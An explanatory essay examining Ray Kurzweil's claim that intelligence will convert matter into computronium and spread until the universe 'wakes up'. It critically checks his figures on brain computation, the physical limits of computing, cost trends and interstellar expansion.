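# Ray Kurzweil on computronium and the claim that the universe will "wake up"

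## What Kurzweil claims, from the 2001 essay to the 2024 book

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who now works on AI at Google. He built early systems for text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis, including the first machine that read print aloud for blind people. His largest forecast is that intelligence originating in human brains will turn the matter around it into computers and spread outward from Earth until the whole universe "wakes up".

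Kurzweil rates both brains and computers in calculations per second (cps). Depending on the passage, a calculation is a processor instruction, a signal crossing a synapse or a bit changing state inside an atom, so his comparisons are less precise than the exponents make them look. Computronium is matter organized so that it computes as much as physics allows. Smart matter, his earlier phrase, is matter saturated with intelligent processes, meaning that all the available matter and energy in a region has been turned into a substrate for intelligence. Smart matter is intelligent by definition, but computronium could run nonsense or nothing at all, so an argument from computronium to smart matter has to explain how the matter comes to run intelligent processes.

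Popular accounts credit the word "computronium" to the computer scientists Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, but the written evidence for this is thin. Sophia Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that in 1991 the pair coined a related term, "programmable matter", for their CAM-8 machine, which works like an array of pixels. By November 1998 "computronium" was in use on the Extropians mailing list, a forum of early transhumanists. When another member asked Eugene Leitl (1998) whether he had coined the word, his reply connected the idea to Margolus by citing Margolus's paper "Crystalline Computation", which predicts that the most powerful computers of the distant future will be large crystals of identical computing elements.

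### From smart matter to the Sixth Epoch

Kurzweil (2001) makes an early version of the claim near the end of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a long essay on technological progress, where he tries to explain why radio searches for extraterrestrials have found nothing. He argues that within a couple of centuries of inventing computing, a species' machine intelligence would fill nearly all the matter nearby and then expand at close to the speed of light. Since nobody has seen such an expansion, he concludes that humans are probably ahead of any other species. He sets aside how intelligence would fill matter as "another complex issue", but claims that the resulting smart matter, while still obeying the laws of physics, would exploit them so well that intelligence could overcome gravity and "create the Universe it wants".

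The next year he presented the idea at a meeting that had just heard from cosmologists. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2002) said that human intelligence will "trump cosmology". As a precedent, he noted that big asteroids have struck Earth every few tens of millions of years and changed the course of evolution, but the next one will probably meet a civilization that can detect and destroy it. This example supports the point that intelligence can change physical outcomes without breaking physical law, though steering galaxies would take far more than destroying an asteroid.

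In the talk, Kurzweil also says that computing can grow "in", by using finer and finer grains of matter, or "out", by using more matter. He expects inward growth to reach a barrier somewhere around the scale of quarks, and he thinks computing will expand into space partly because of that limit.

The "wake up" wording is older than the book that made it familiar. *Ray Kurzweil on the purpose of life*, a blog post from December 2003, quotes Kurzweil's prediction that the "dumb matter" around us will wake up and become "sublimely intelligent", and that eventually the whole universe will follow. In an interview, *The technology of universal intelligence*, he describes the same process in engineering terms, saying that people will convert most of the matter and energy in our area into efficiently organized processes for running intelligence. He treats the waking and the reorganizing as one event.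 He may be right, but a sceptic would want him to argue that they are the same.

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives saturation the definite meaning it lacked in the 2001 essay. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil writes that intelligence will saturate matter by reorganizing it "to provide an optimal level of computation". Chapter 3 sets the ceiling for that level by putting the physical limit on computing between 10^42 and 10^50 cps for a kilogram of matter.

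That opening chapter also sets the claim inside a history of the universe in six stages. In each one information takes a new form, and each stage uses the products of the one before:

1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
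5. The merger of technology with human intelligence. This is where Kurzweil's Singularity begins, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up", in which intelligence, by then mostly nonbiological, spreads from Earth and saturates the matter and energy it reaches.

Kurzweil regards the Sixth Epoch as the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. Only four epochs in his series are complete, and he picked and named them knowing where he wanted the series to go. A good part of the scheme's appeal is that the last stage looks like a natural continuation, but the case for it has to come from the physics and the forecasts in chapters 3 and 6. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he puts the universe's total capacity for intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second and predicts that acceleration will continue "until the entire universe is at our fingertips".

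In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reduces the idea to one sentence. He goes through the six epochs again in the first chapter and places humanity in the fourth. He expects the fifth to begin in 2029, when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He writes only that, in the sixth, intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computronium, "matter organized at the ultimate density of computation". He doesn't remark that his word has changed since 2001, from one that implies a mind to one that implies only a computer. But he does open the chapter with a related point, that his 2005 book described "the basis of consciousness as information".

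### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil relies on the law of accelerating returns to get from today's chips to the limits of physics. According to this law, evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage helps to build the next. For example, engineers use better computers to design better computers. Investment creates a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, and the growth rate itself increases.

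The law is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil accepts that any single method follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he claims that another method takes over as the old one levels off. In computing this has happened four times, as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expects three-dimensional circuits to come next.

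Kurzweil's 2001 essay has a small mathematical model of this. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the money people spend on computing. Assume that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to N times V. With constant spending this gives

dW/dt = kW,

and W grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, at rate c, the equation becomes

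dW/dt = k·e^(ct)·W,

with the solution W = W₀·exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)], an exponential inside an exponential. (The formula in the essay is not quite this. It reduces to an exponent in t², and the later *SingularityisNear Appendix* has the double exponential.) The trouble is that the acceleration goes in with the assumptions. Somebody who thinks that each improvement is harder to find than the last would write down a different equation for knowledge and get slower growth, possibly much slower.

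The argument therefore depends on the historical record. For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The growth rate itself appeared to be growing. His later figures show continued exponential growth but no further acceleration. In the 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which fits his current figure of one doubling about every sixteen months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year, and eighteen yearly doublings would have meant a factor of roughly 260,000.

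He has also narrowed his statement of the law. In 2001 he applied it to every evolutionary process since the first cells. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he confines it to information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

### How much computing equals a brain

To convert cps into a number of human minds, Kurzweil needs a figure for one brain. In 2001 he multiplied a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 cps. Ten billion people would then have 2 × 10^26 cps between them, and 10^26 became his standard figure for all of humanity.

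In chapter 3 of the 2005 book, he instead takes a part of the brain whose function someone has reproduced in software and scales up the computing it required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for the retina. Its image-processing part detects edges and motion about ten million times per second, and Moravec's experience with robot vision suggested that each detection takes about a hundred computer instructions. That is 10^9 instructions per second for 0.02 grams of neurons. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so the total is roughly 10^14 instructions per second.

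Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14 cps for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10^4 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needed 10^8 cps. At that rate, the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 cps.

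Kurzweil rounds these estimates up to 10^16 calculations per second (cps) to be safe, and holds that this is enough to reproduce human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence. Copying a particular person, including their memories and skills, might require simulating individual neurons. He calculates that the brain's 10^14 connections, each able to reset in five milliseconds, produce about 10^16 synaptic events per second. Modelling the cell's complicated behaviour takes about a thousand calculations per event, which brings the total to 10^19 cps.

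Kurzweil kept the figure of 10^16 but changed its justification. In 2001 it was a count of events at the connections between neurons. By 2005 that count was only an ingredient of the 10^19 estimate, and 10^16 had become a rounded-up extrapolation from models of a few brain regions. The extrapolation is the weak part because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per gram, or per neuron, as the retina, the auditory system and the cerebellum. These were the regions researchers could model in 2005, and it isn't obvious that they are typical of the tissue people use to plan or reason.

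Later estimates are mostly lower. In the second chapter of the 2024 book, Kurzweil lowers his own to about 10^14 operations per second, because neurons seem to fire closer to once a second than 200 times. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached an even lower figure in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compared the computing power that trained neural networks need for tasks such as classifying an image with the share of the brain that does similar work. On that comparison, a machine with 10^15 operations per second is about a thousand times faster than a brain, which puts the brain near 10^12. His method covers running a trained network and leaves out the much larger amount of computing needed to train it.

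Brain estimates of 10^12 and 10^19 cps differ by a factor of ten million. That difference matters somewhat for the date at which a computer matches a brain, because with yearly doublings every factor of a thousand takes ten years. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a similar calculation. He calculates that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 cps and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess about how much computation it takes to disrupt society. The brain figure hardly matters for computronium, because a kilogram at 10^42 cps would exceed even the highest brain estimate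 by 23 orders of magnitude.

### The argument in five premises

Kurzweil nowhere sets the argument out as a list, but it comes apart into five claims, which need quite different kinds of evidence.

1. **A kilogram of matter can, in principle, perform an enormous amount of computation.** This is a question for physics, and the 2005 book is where he first answers it in detail.
2. **Technology will approach that limit.** Kurzweil reasons that a civilization with 10^42 cps per kilogram will use that intelligence to find a way to 10^43, then to 10^44, and so on until it is very close to the ceiling. Here the law of accelerating returns has to hold far outside the range in which anybody has observed it.
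3. **The computing will spread through space.** He expects it to travel at nearly the speed of light, or to get around that limit if there is any way to do so. The premise is partly about physics and partly about motive, since he takes it that an intelligence which has used up its surroundings will want to expand.
4. **Suitably organized computation is intelligence.** "Suitably organized" carries most of the load. Kurzweil grants in the 2001 essay that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and he looks to the reverse engineering of the brain for the software.
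5. **A universe filled with such computation is awake.** If the word means only that matter everywhere takes part in intelligent processes, this follows from the third and fourth premises. If it means that there is something it is like to be that universe, or that it has a single mind, it does not follow, and Kurzweil needs a theory of consciousness as well.

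## How much computation a kilogram of matter could perform

Kurzweil estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform between 10^42 and 10^50 calculations per second (cps). The upper figure is based on the energy in a kilogram and has a long history in physics. The lower is a much rougher estimate based on the activity of atoms in a rock.

### The ceiling set by energy

In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a professor at Berkeley, made a quick estimate of how fast matter could process information. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) restates it as a limit of E/h state changes per second for a system with energy E, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A mass m has energy mc², so Bremermann's limit for one kilogram is mc²/h, about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. The limit is based on the idea that energy in quantum mechanics works like a frequency. Margolus explains in *Counting distinct states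 in physical dynamics* (2021) that doubling every energy in a system makes it evolve twice as fast.

The figure Kurzweil uses comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a 2000 paper by the MIT professor Seth Lloyd. Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs at the limits set by physics. He noted that critics had faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, and he relied instead on a theorem that Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*.

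The theorem concerns the time a quantum system needs to reach a state that a measurement could distinguish from the starting state with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 has to make exactly this kind of move. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. Let the system be a superposition of energy levels Eₙ with probabilities pₙ, and count energy from the lowest level. After time t, its overlap with the starting state is

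S(t) = Σ pₙ·e^(−iEₙt/ħ),

where ħ is h/2π. The overlap starts at 1 and has to fall to 0. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π)·Im S,

where E is the average energy. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so t must be at least πħ/2E. A logic gate with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

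Lloyd's limit applies to both parallel and serial machines, because dividing the energy among N gates makes each gate run N times slower and leaves the total rate unchanged. A kilogram has 9 × 10^16 joules of mass-energy, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Kurzweil gets the formula slightly wrong. In chapter 3 of the 2005 book he writes Lloyd's limit as π times energy divided by Planck's constant, or πE/h. Lloyd's expression uses ħ, which is h/2π, so the π's cancel and the limit equals 4E/h. Kurzweil's version is about a fifth too low, which doesn't change the order of magnitude. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* makes a bigger correction for a machine that runs through a long series of distinct states, giving its limit as 2E/h, half of Lloyd's figure. Kurzweil describes Lloyd as building on the work of Bremermann and the nanotechnology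 theorist Robert Freitas, but he takes both the laptop and the number from Lloyd.

Memory has a separate limit. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂W bits, and its entropy measures W. Lloyd estimates the maximum entropy of a kilogram in a litre by treating it as pure radiation, and gets 2.1 × 10^31 bits at about 600 million degrees. Kurzweil's upper figure requires these conditions. The "hot computer", a kilogram that uses all its mass as energy, would no longer contain atoms. Lloyd (2001), in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

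Lloyd says there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious the designers. Errors alone are a severe problem, because the laptop has to radiate its faulty bits away through its surface. To avoid overheating, it must make fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun puts out. Kurzweil acknowledges the explosion and says the machine will need "some careful packaging", but he still expects technology to get very close to the limit.

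### Whether energy really limits speed

Lloyd's theorem shows that a kilogram of matter cannot exceed 5 × 10^50 operations per second, but this upper bound is not evidence that it can come close to that rate. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) makes the same point about quantum speed limits in general, noting that a useful computer needs far more structure than a system that merely passes through a series of orthogonal states.

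Some physicists doubt that energy sets even an upper bound on computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the program gets longer. Whereas an ordinary computer is at one step at a time, Jordan's machine is in a superposition of about as many steps as the whole program has. A clock register tracks which step each part of the superposition has reached. He pads the program with idle steps at both ends, so the machine starts with no work done and finishes with the answer complete. The superposition moves through the program like a wave. Because it overlaps heavily with its own earlier states, it passes through only about three orthogonal states, no matter how many gates the program has. In his worked example, a measurement at the end has at least an 88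 percent chance of finding the computation finished.

In *Complexity Is Simple!* (2017), Cottrell and Montero trace the gap in Lloyd's argument to his assumption that each gate takes the machine to an orthogonal state. This is true of classical logic, but a quantum gate may change the state only slightly, and they know of no useful speed limit for such gates. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017) gives a simple example with one qubit.

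Margolus replied that Jordan's argument ignores momentum. A computer that works quickly, one step at a time, needs small parts close together, and its signals have to be small in all three dimensions. Confining a signal to a small space takes momentum, and therefore energy. Spreading the signal out along its path, as Jordan does, leaves it just as confined in the other two dimensions. Margolus concluded that each step still has a minimum energy.

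The two are closer than they look, because Jordan doesn't believe in unlimited speed either. His construction would need stronger and stronger forces between components to reach it, and he leaves open whether the machine would work despite noise. He suggests that assuming a maximum signal speed and a maximum density of components would restore a limit. An operation on two neighbouring quantum bits would then take at least as long as a signal takes to cross the gap between them. With one quantum bit on each of a kilogram's 10^25 atoms, about 3 × 10^-10 metres apart, light crosses the gap in 10^-18 seconds, which gives a second ceiling of roughly 10^43 operations per second for the whole kilogram. That is ten million times below the hot computer's rate and just above Kurzweil's lower figure.

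### The cold computer

Kurzweil bases the lower figure on an ordinary one-kilogram rock, whose atoms share electrons, change their spins and generate rapidly changing electromagnetic fields. He estimates that the rock holds at least 10^27 bits of memory and that each bit changes state 10^15 times per second, which gives 10^42 cps. Whether this activity counts as computation matters mostly for the later argument about minds. He grants that the rock does no useful work, since its atoms are arranged more or less at random, but argues that if engineers arranged them purposefully, they would have a "cold computer" made of ordinary matter that gives off almost no heat.

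Lloyd makes nearly the same calculation for ordinary matter and gets 10^40 operations per second. He uses the same 10^15 operations per bit per second, but counts one bit for each of the 10^25 nuclei, while Kurzweil counts a hundred.

Kurzweil supports the larger number with an experiment at the University of Oklahoma, in which researchers stored 1,024 bits in the magnetic interactions of a molecule with nineteen hydrogen atoms. He counts this as about fifty bits per atom. I don't think a single molecule can have held that much, because by Lloyd's rule nineteen two-state spins can register only nineteen bits. Magnetic resonance picks up the combined signal of a vast number of identical molecules, and that signal can carry a richer pattern than any one molecule can.

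A thermodynamic estimate is similar. In Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing*, one bit corresponds to 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin of entropy. A kilogram of quartz at room temperature has an entropy of about 690 joules per kelvin, which comes to 7 × 10^25 bits, or two to three per atom.

Energy also limits how many bits each atom could hold. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a bit that flips 10^15 times a second needs about 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, which is roughly the energy of a covalent bond, according to Reilly and Lloyd (2025) in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. One such bit per atom is conceivable, but a hundred would give every atom the energy of a hundred chemical bonds, and no solid holds together under those conditions. So 10^40 operations per second is much easier to defend than 10^42.

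### Getting rid of the heat

The cold computer also has to stay cold, but in 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat when it destroys information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. Since the laws of physics run backward as well as forward, the missing information can't disappear, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. The minimum heat given off per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

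A kilogram of matter that erased 10^42 bits a second would give off 3 × 10^21 watts of heat, more than ten thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The problem gets worse as the computer gets bigger, because heat leaves through the surface. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) points out that the speed of a computer that erases information therefore ultimately depends on its surface area rather than its volume.

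Reversible computing avoids the energy loss from erasing bits by never erasing any. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, and if the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. His machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backward to clear its memory. Reversible logic isn't sufficient by itself, because a logically reversible gate with electrical resistance still warms up. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) distinguishes logical reversibility, where each output comes from exactly one input, from thermodynamic reversibility, where the physical process can run backward.

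Kurzweil explains reversible computing at length and acknowledges two exceptions, since copying out the answer and correcting errors both produce heat. In his example, one error per 10^10 operations cuts the energy requirement by a factor of 10^10 but doesn't eliminate it. The one-kilogram cold computer would still give off 3 × 10^11 watts, the output of about three hundred large power stations. Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives a higher figure, because an error with probability ε adds about ε·log(1/ε) bits of entropy, which here multiplies the heat by about thirty. To get down to a kilowatt or two, the machine could make only about one error in 10^20 operations.

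Existing hardware is far from this. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a current transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation, tens of thousands of times Landauer's minimum. At that rate, 10^42 operations per second would take a quarter of the Sun's output. Engineers can recover some of the energy with adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower their voltages gradually. But Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, notes that these circuits still move thousands of times kT at each logic node. He proposes using electron spins in quantum dots instead, and calculates that a gate could use less than kT ln 2 at 4 kelvin, with devices somewhat better than those already demonstrated.

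Superconducting circuits have got further. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports circuits that move bits while dissipating less energy than that limit. This doesn't break Landauer's principle, because a shift register passes bits along without needing to erase them. The result is evidence that the principle of reversible computing works in hardware, though moving bits is much easier than general-purpose computing.

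Speed is the harder problem for Kurzweil. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, adiabatic operation trades speed for energy roughly one for one. In the cold computer, every bit must change 10^15 times a second with almost no energy loss. These two requirements conflict in the reversible circuits that engineers can build today.

### The designs Kurzweil cites

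Kurzweil also cites more detailed designs, all of which fall far short of 10^42 cps per kilogram. Drexler's nanocomputer is entirely mechanical and computes by sliding tiny rods, which spring back after each calculation and so reverse it. A cubic centimetre holds a trillion processors and performs 10^21 cps, about as much as Reilly and Lloyd estimate for all the world's electronic computers. If the machine is as dense as diamond, a kilogram performs about 3 × 10^23 cps. Anders Sandberg, whom Kurzweil describes as a neuroscientist, has designed planet-scale computers. His Zeus gets 10^61 cps from 10^25 kilograms, somewhat more than the mass of Earth, and his Uranos gets 10^51 cps from 10^24 kilograms.

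| Machine | Operations per second per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Drexler's nanocomputer | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Sandberg's Uranos | 10^27 |
| Sandberg's Zeus | 10^36 |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 10^40 |
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 10^42 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 |

Drexler's machine is the most conservative of these, yet a kilogram of it would match thirty million brains at Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 cps each. The claim that matter can compute vastly more than brains do therefore holds even if both of Kurzweil's limits are far too high. The table doesn't support the claim that technology will get close to those limits. Drexler's machine is about eighteen orders of magnitude below the cold computer, and nobody has built either one.

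### From 10^42 upward

Kurzweil expects engineers to close the gap between the two limits through successive tenfold gains, not by working backward from the ultimate limit. He argues that each gain provides the intelligence needed to find the next. He calls the range between the limits complex and leaves the technical issues out of the chapter.

His timetable for the first stage already looks too fast. In the 2005 book he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 cps by the mid-2040s and 10^42 by 2080, which would take 53 doublings in about 35 years, or one every eight months. At the rate in his 2024 figures, one doubling every sixteen months, the same increase would take about seventy years. The trend also measures computation per dollar, which can keep rising as manufacturing gets cheaper, even if computation per kilogram stays the same.

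Beyond 10^42 operations per second, further increases would be unlike those engineers have achieved so far. If Lloyd's formula holds, ten times the speed needs ten times the energy in the gates. At 10^44, a kilogram would have to hold about four thousand times the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases, and at 10^48, about twice the energy from completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium. All of that energy would have to stay in place and under precise control. Greater intelligence might make that possible, but it can't reduce the energy the formula requires.

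If Jordan is right that energy is not the real limit, the limit is instead how closely components can be packed. The estimate of 10^43 already assumes parts the size of atoms, so exceeding it would then require picotechnology, engineering with structures much smaller than atoms. How electrons settle around nuclei determines the size of atoms, and the far denser matter in white dwarfs and neutron stars stays dense only under enormous gravity. Kurzweil expects that components can keep shrinking almost to the scale of quarks, which would require some way around these obstacles. His appeal to the ingenuity of later engineers doesn't supply one, since the same appeal would support any technology that physics hasn't yet ruled out.

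## How far and how fast the computing could spread

Kurzweil gets his largest numbers by multiplying a computing limit per kilogram by the mass available. In chapter 6 of the 2005 book he puts the mass of the solar system at about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. At the hot computer's 10^50 cps per kilogram, that comes to 10^80 cps, which he calls a crude upper bound. If only 0.05 percent of the mass went to computing, he gets 10^69 cps with cold computers and 10^77 with hot ones.

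Even that small share is 10^27 kilograms, about half the mass of Jupiter, and would be hard to find. By Kurzweil's count, the solar system outside the Sun has only 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of elements heavier than hydrogen and helium, so engineers would have to build mostly with those two gases or extract heavier elements from the Sun. Sandberg's Uranos is a "Matrioshka brain", made of nested shells around a star in which each shell runs on the heat from the one inside it. Its 10^51 cps is eighteen orders of magnitude below the cold total.

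Kurzweil gives 10^90 calculations per second (cps) for the whole universe, which doesn't fit his figure of 10^80 cps for the solar system. Ten billion such solar systems would reach 10^90 cps, and the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars. He credits the 10^90 figure to Lloyd and says it comes from dividing the energy of all the matter in the universe, about 10^80 particles, by Planck's constant. But that calculation gives about 10^103 cps for 10^80 hydrogen atoms at 1.5 × 10^-10 joules each.

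In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. Over its entire history, that is roughly 10^102 operations per second. Kurzweil also reports the 10^90 bits, so he seems to have used Lloyd's figure for memory as the number of operations per second too. The mistake weakens his own case, since it makes the universe's capacity about a trillion times too small.

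### Computing per dollar

Kurzweil's 2005 price projection reaches 10^42 calculations per second (cps) for a thousand dollars in 2080 and continues to 10^60 in 2100. A trillion dollars would then buy 10^69 cps, which is his total for the whole solar system with cold computing. The projection requires computing per dollar to double in less and less time, but Kurzweil now puts the doubling time at a steady sixteen months or so.

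Steady doubling leads to much later dates. A hardware table in *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent chips at between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second for a thousand dollars. The count depends on the precision of the arithmetic: Nvidia's H100 chip scores twice as high with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit ones. That matters little here, because a factor of two moves every date by only sixteen months. Starting from 10^14 in 2023:

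| Computing for $1,000 | Kurzweil's 2005 projection | Doubling every sixteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 cps | mid-2040s | about 2076 |
| 10^42 cps | 2080 | about 2147 |
| 10^60 cps | 2100 | about 2227 |

In 2100 a thousand dollars would buy about 10^31 cps, nearly thirty orders of magnitude short of his projection.

Another problem with the projection of 10^60 cps is the amount of matter it needs. At 10^42 cps per kilogram, a thousand dollars would have to buy 10^18 kilograms of finished cold computer, about the mass of an asteroid ninety kilometres across. Hot computers would cut this to ten million tonnes. Either way, matter and the work of rearranging it would have to become almost free, and a century of data on calculators and chips is no evidence that they will. Lifting half of Jupiter out of its own gravity would take about 1.4 × 10^36 joules, the Sun's entire output for more than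 a century. A civilization could get the energy faster by fusing some of Jupiter's hydrogen, but it would also have to get rid of the heat faster.

Some critics doubt that even steady doubling will last. The forecaster Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to be an S-curve. He estimates that growth after Kurzweil's "knee", the point where the curve appears to bend sharply upward, will be only about ten times the growth achieved by then. This is hard to test because a true exponential has no knee, and where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If the knee was in 2005, computing per dollar has already exceeded Modis's estimate, growing about 11,200-fold since, but Kurzweil now places the steep part of the curve in the early 2020s.

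In a later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis points out that an exponential trend in "cosmic" milestones implied new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Using an S-curve instead, he expects the next around 2033. But what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment, and a defender of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone or deep learning.

The amount of work behind Moore's law is better evidence. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling at the same pace grew eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014. Transistors also have little room left to shrink. The smallest yet made are about 0.3 nanometres across, and a silicon atom is about 0.2.

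Kurzweil answers that new technologies will replace transistors, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. According to the chapter, nothing guarantees that a replacement will arrive on schedule, and his candidate from 2005, three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, has not taken over. Four past replacements are a short record for predicting the many more he needs. The eighteenfold increase in research effort troubles him less, because he expects machines to do the research. If they do, research effort can grow along with computing, but his prediction still depends on the returns on that effort not falling faster than the effort grows.

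### Sending computers to the stars

Computing already grows outward as people make more chips, as well as inward as each chip becomes more powerful. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil reports that the number of chips rises by about 8.3 percent a year, and he expects outward growth to speed up once engineers approach the limits of how much a kilogram of matter can compute. After they have used the matter and energy of the solar system, he writes, "we will have no choice but to expand outward".

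Kurzweil would send self-replicating nanobots instead of people. Trillions of them, each a few microns across, would leave at close to the speed of light. A few would settle in another planetary system, find carbon and other elements, and build copies of themselves. The new colony could receive its software from home by radio or laser, or assemble it from pieces stored in the nanobots' memories. Once it had grown, it could catch later nanobots that would otherwise fly past.

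Sending out nanobots at close to the speed of light would take surprisingly little energy. A trillion diamond specks one micron across, moving at 99 percent of the speed of light, would carry about 2 × 10^15 joules in total, roughly what a large power station produces in three weeks. Stopping them is harder. An established colony might catch later nanobots, but the first ones would have to slow down by themselves, and Kurzweil doesn't explain how a speck with no room for fuel would do it.

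Interstellar gas would hit small probes too, although Kurzweil says that critics who worry about collisions with interstellar material are thinking of ships full of people. At one atom per cubic centimetre, a typical density within the galaxy, a one-micron probe would hit about ten billion atoms per light-year, or one for every twenty or so atoms it contains. At that speed, each would strike with an energy otherwise found in particle accelerators. Sending trillions of probes helps only if some can survive, and shields would make them heavier. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the current speed record as 0.064 percent of the speed of light, which the Parker Solar Probe reaches by falling toward the Sun.

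Even if the nanobots work perfectly, growth has to slow down, because the volume inside a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows only as the cube of time. The radius has to grow by 26 percent for the volume to double, which takes 26 years at a radius of a hundred light-years and 260 years at a thousand. No improvement in the nanobots could restore a doubling every sixteen months. Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth will "hit a wall" in the twenty-second century if the speed of light is the limit.

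The motive for expanding also weakens with distance. A computer a thousand light-years away would take at least two thousand years to answer a question from home, so it is nearly useless to people there who want more computing power. A civilization might still expand for safety, out of curiosity, or because some of its members want to leave. Kurzweil's stated reason, that the civilization has run out of matter nearby, is a better argument for colonizing the nearest stars than for filling distant galaxies.

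### Getting around the speed of light

Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe by the end of the twenty-second century if there is a way around the speed of light, and over billions of years if there isn't. He would bet on finding a way within a couple of hundred years, though he calls this speculation and doesn't rely on it in his forecasts for this century.

To meet the earlier date, the computing would have to cross the 46 billion light-years to the edge of the observable universe in a century, travelling at more than four hundred million times the speed of light. Kurzweil rightly rejects several apparent ways around the light-speed limit. For example, measuring one of two entangled particles seems to affect the other instantly, but the link transmits only randomness, so it cannot carry a message.

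Kurzweil puts more hope in wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity allows in theory. In a scheme by the physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever, engineers would enlarge a microscopic wormhole, hold it open, and carry one of its mouths to a distant star. In Kurzweil's example, a ship carries the mouth to Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. Clocks on the ship run a hundred times slower than clocks on Earth, so the trip takes three months on board. Because the two mouths stay synchronized through the wormhole, people on Earth could step through to Vega after three months.

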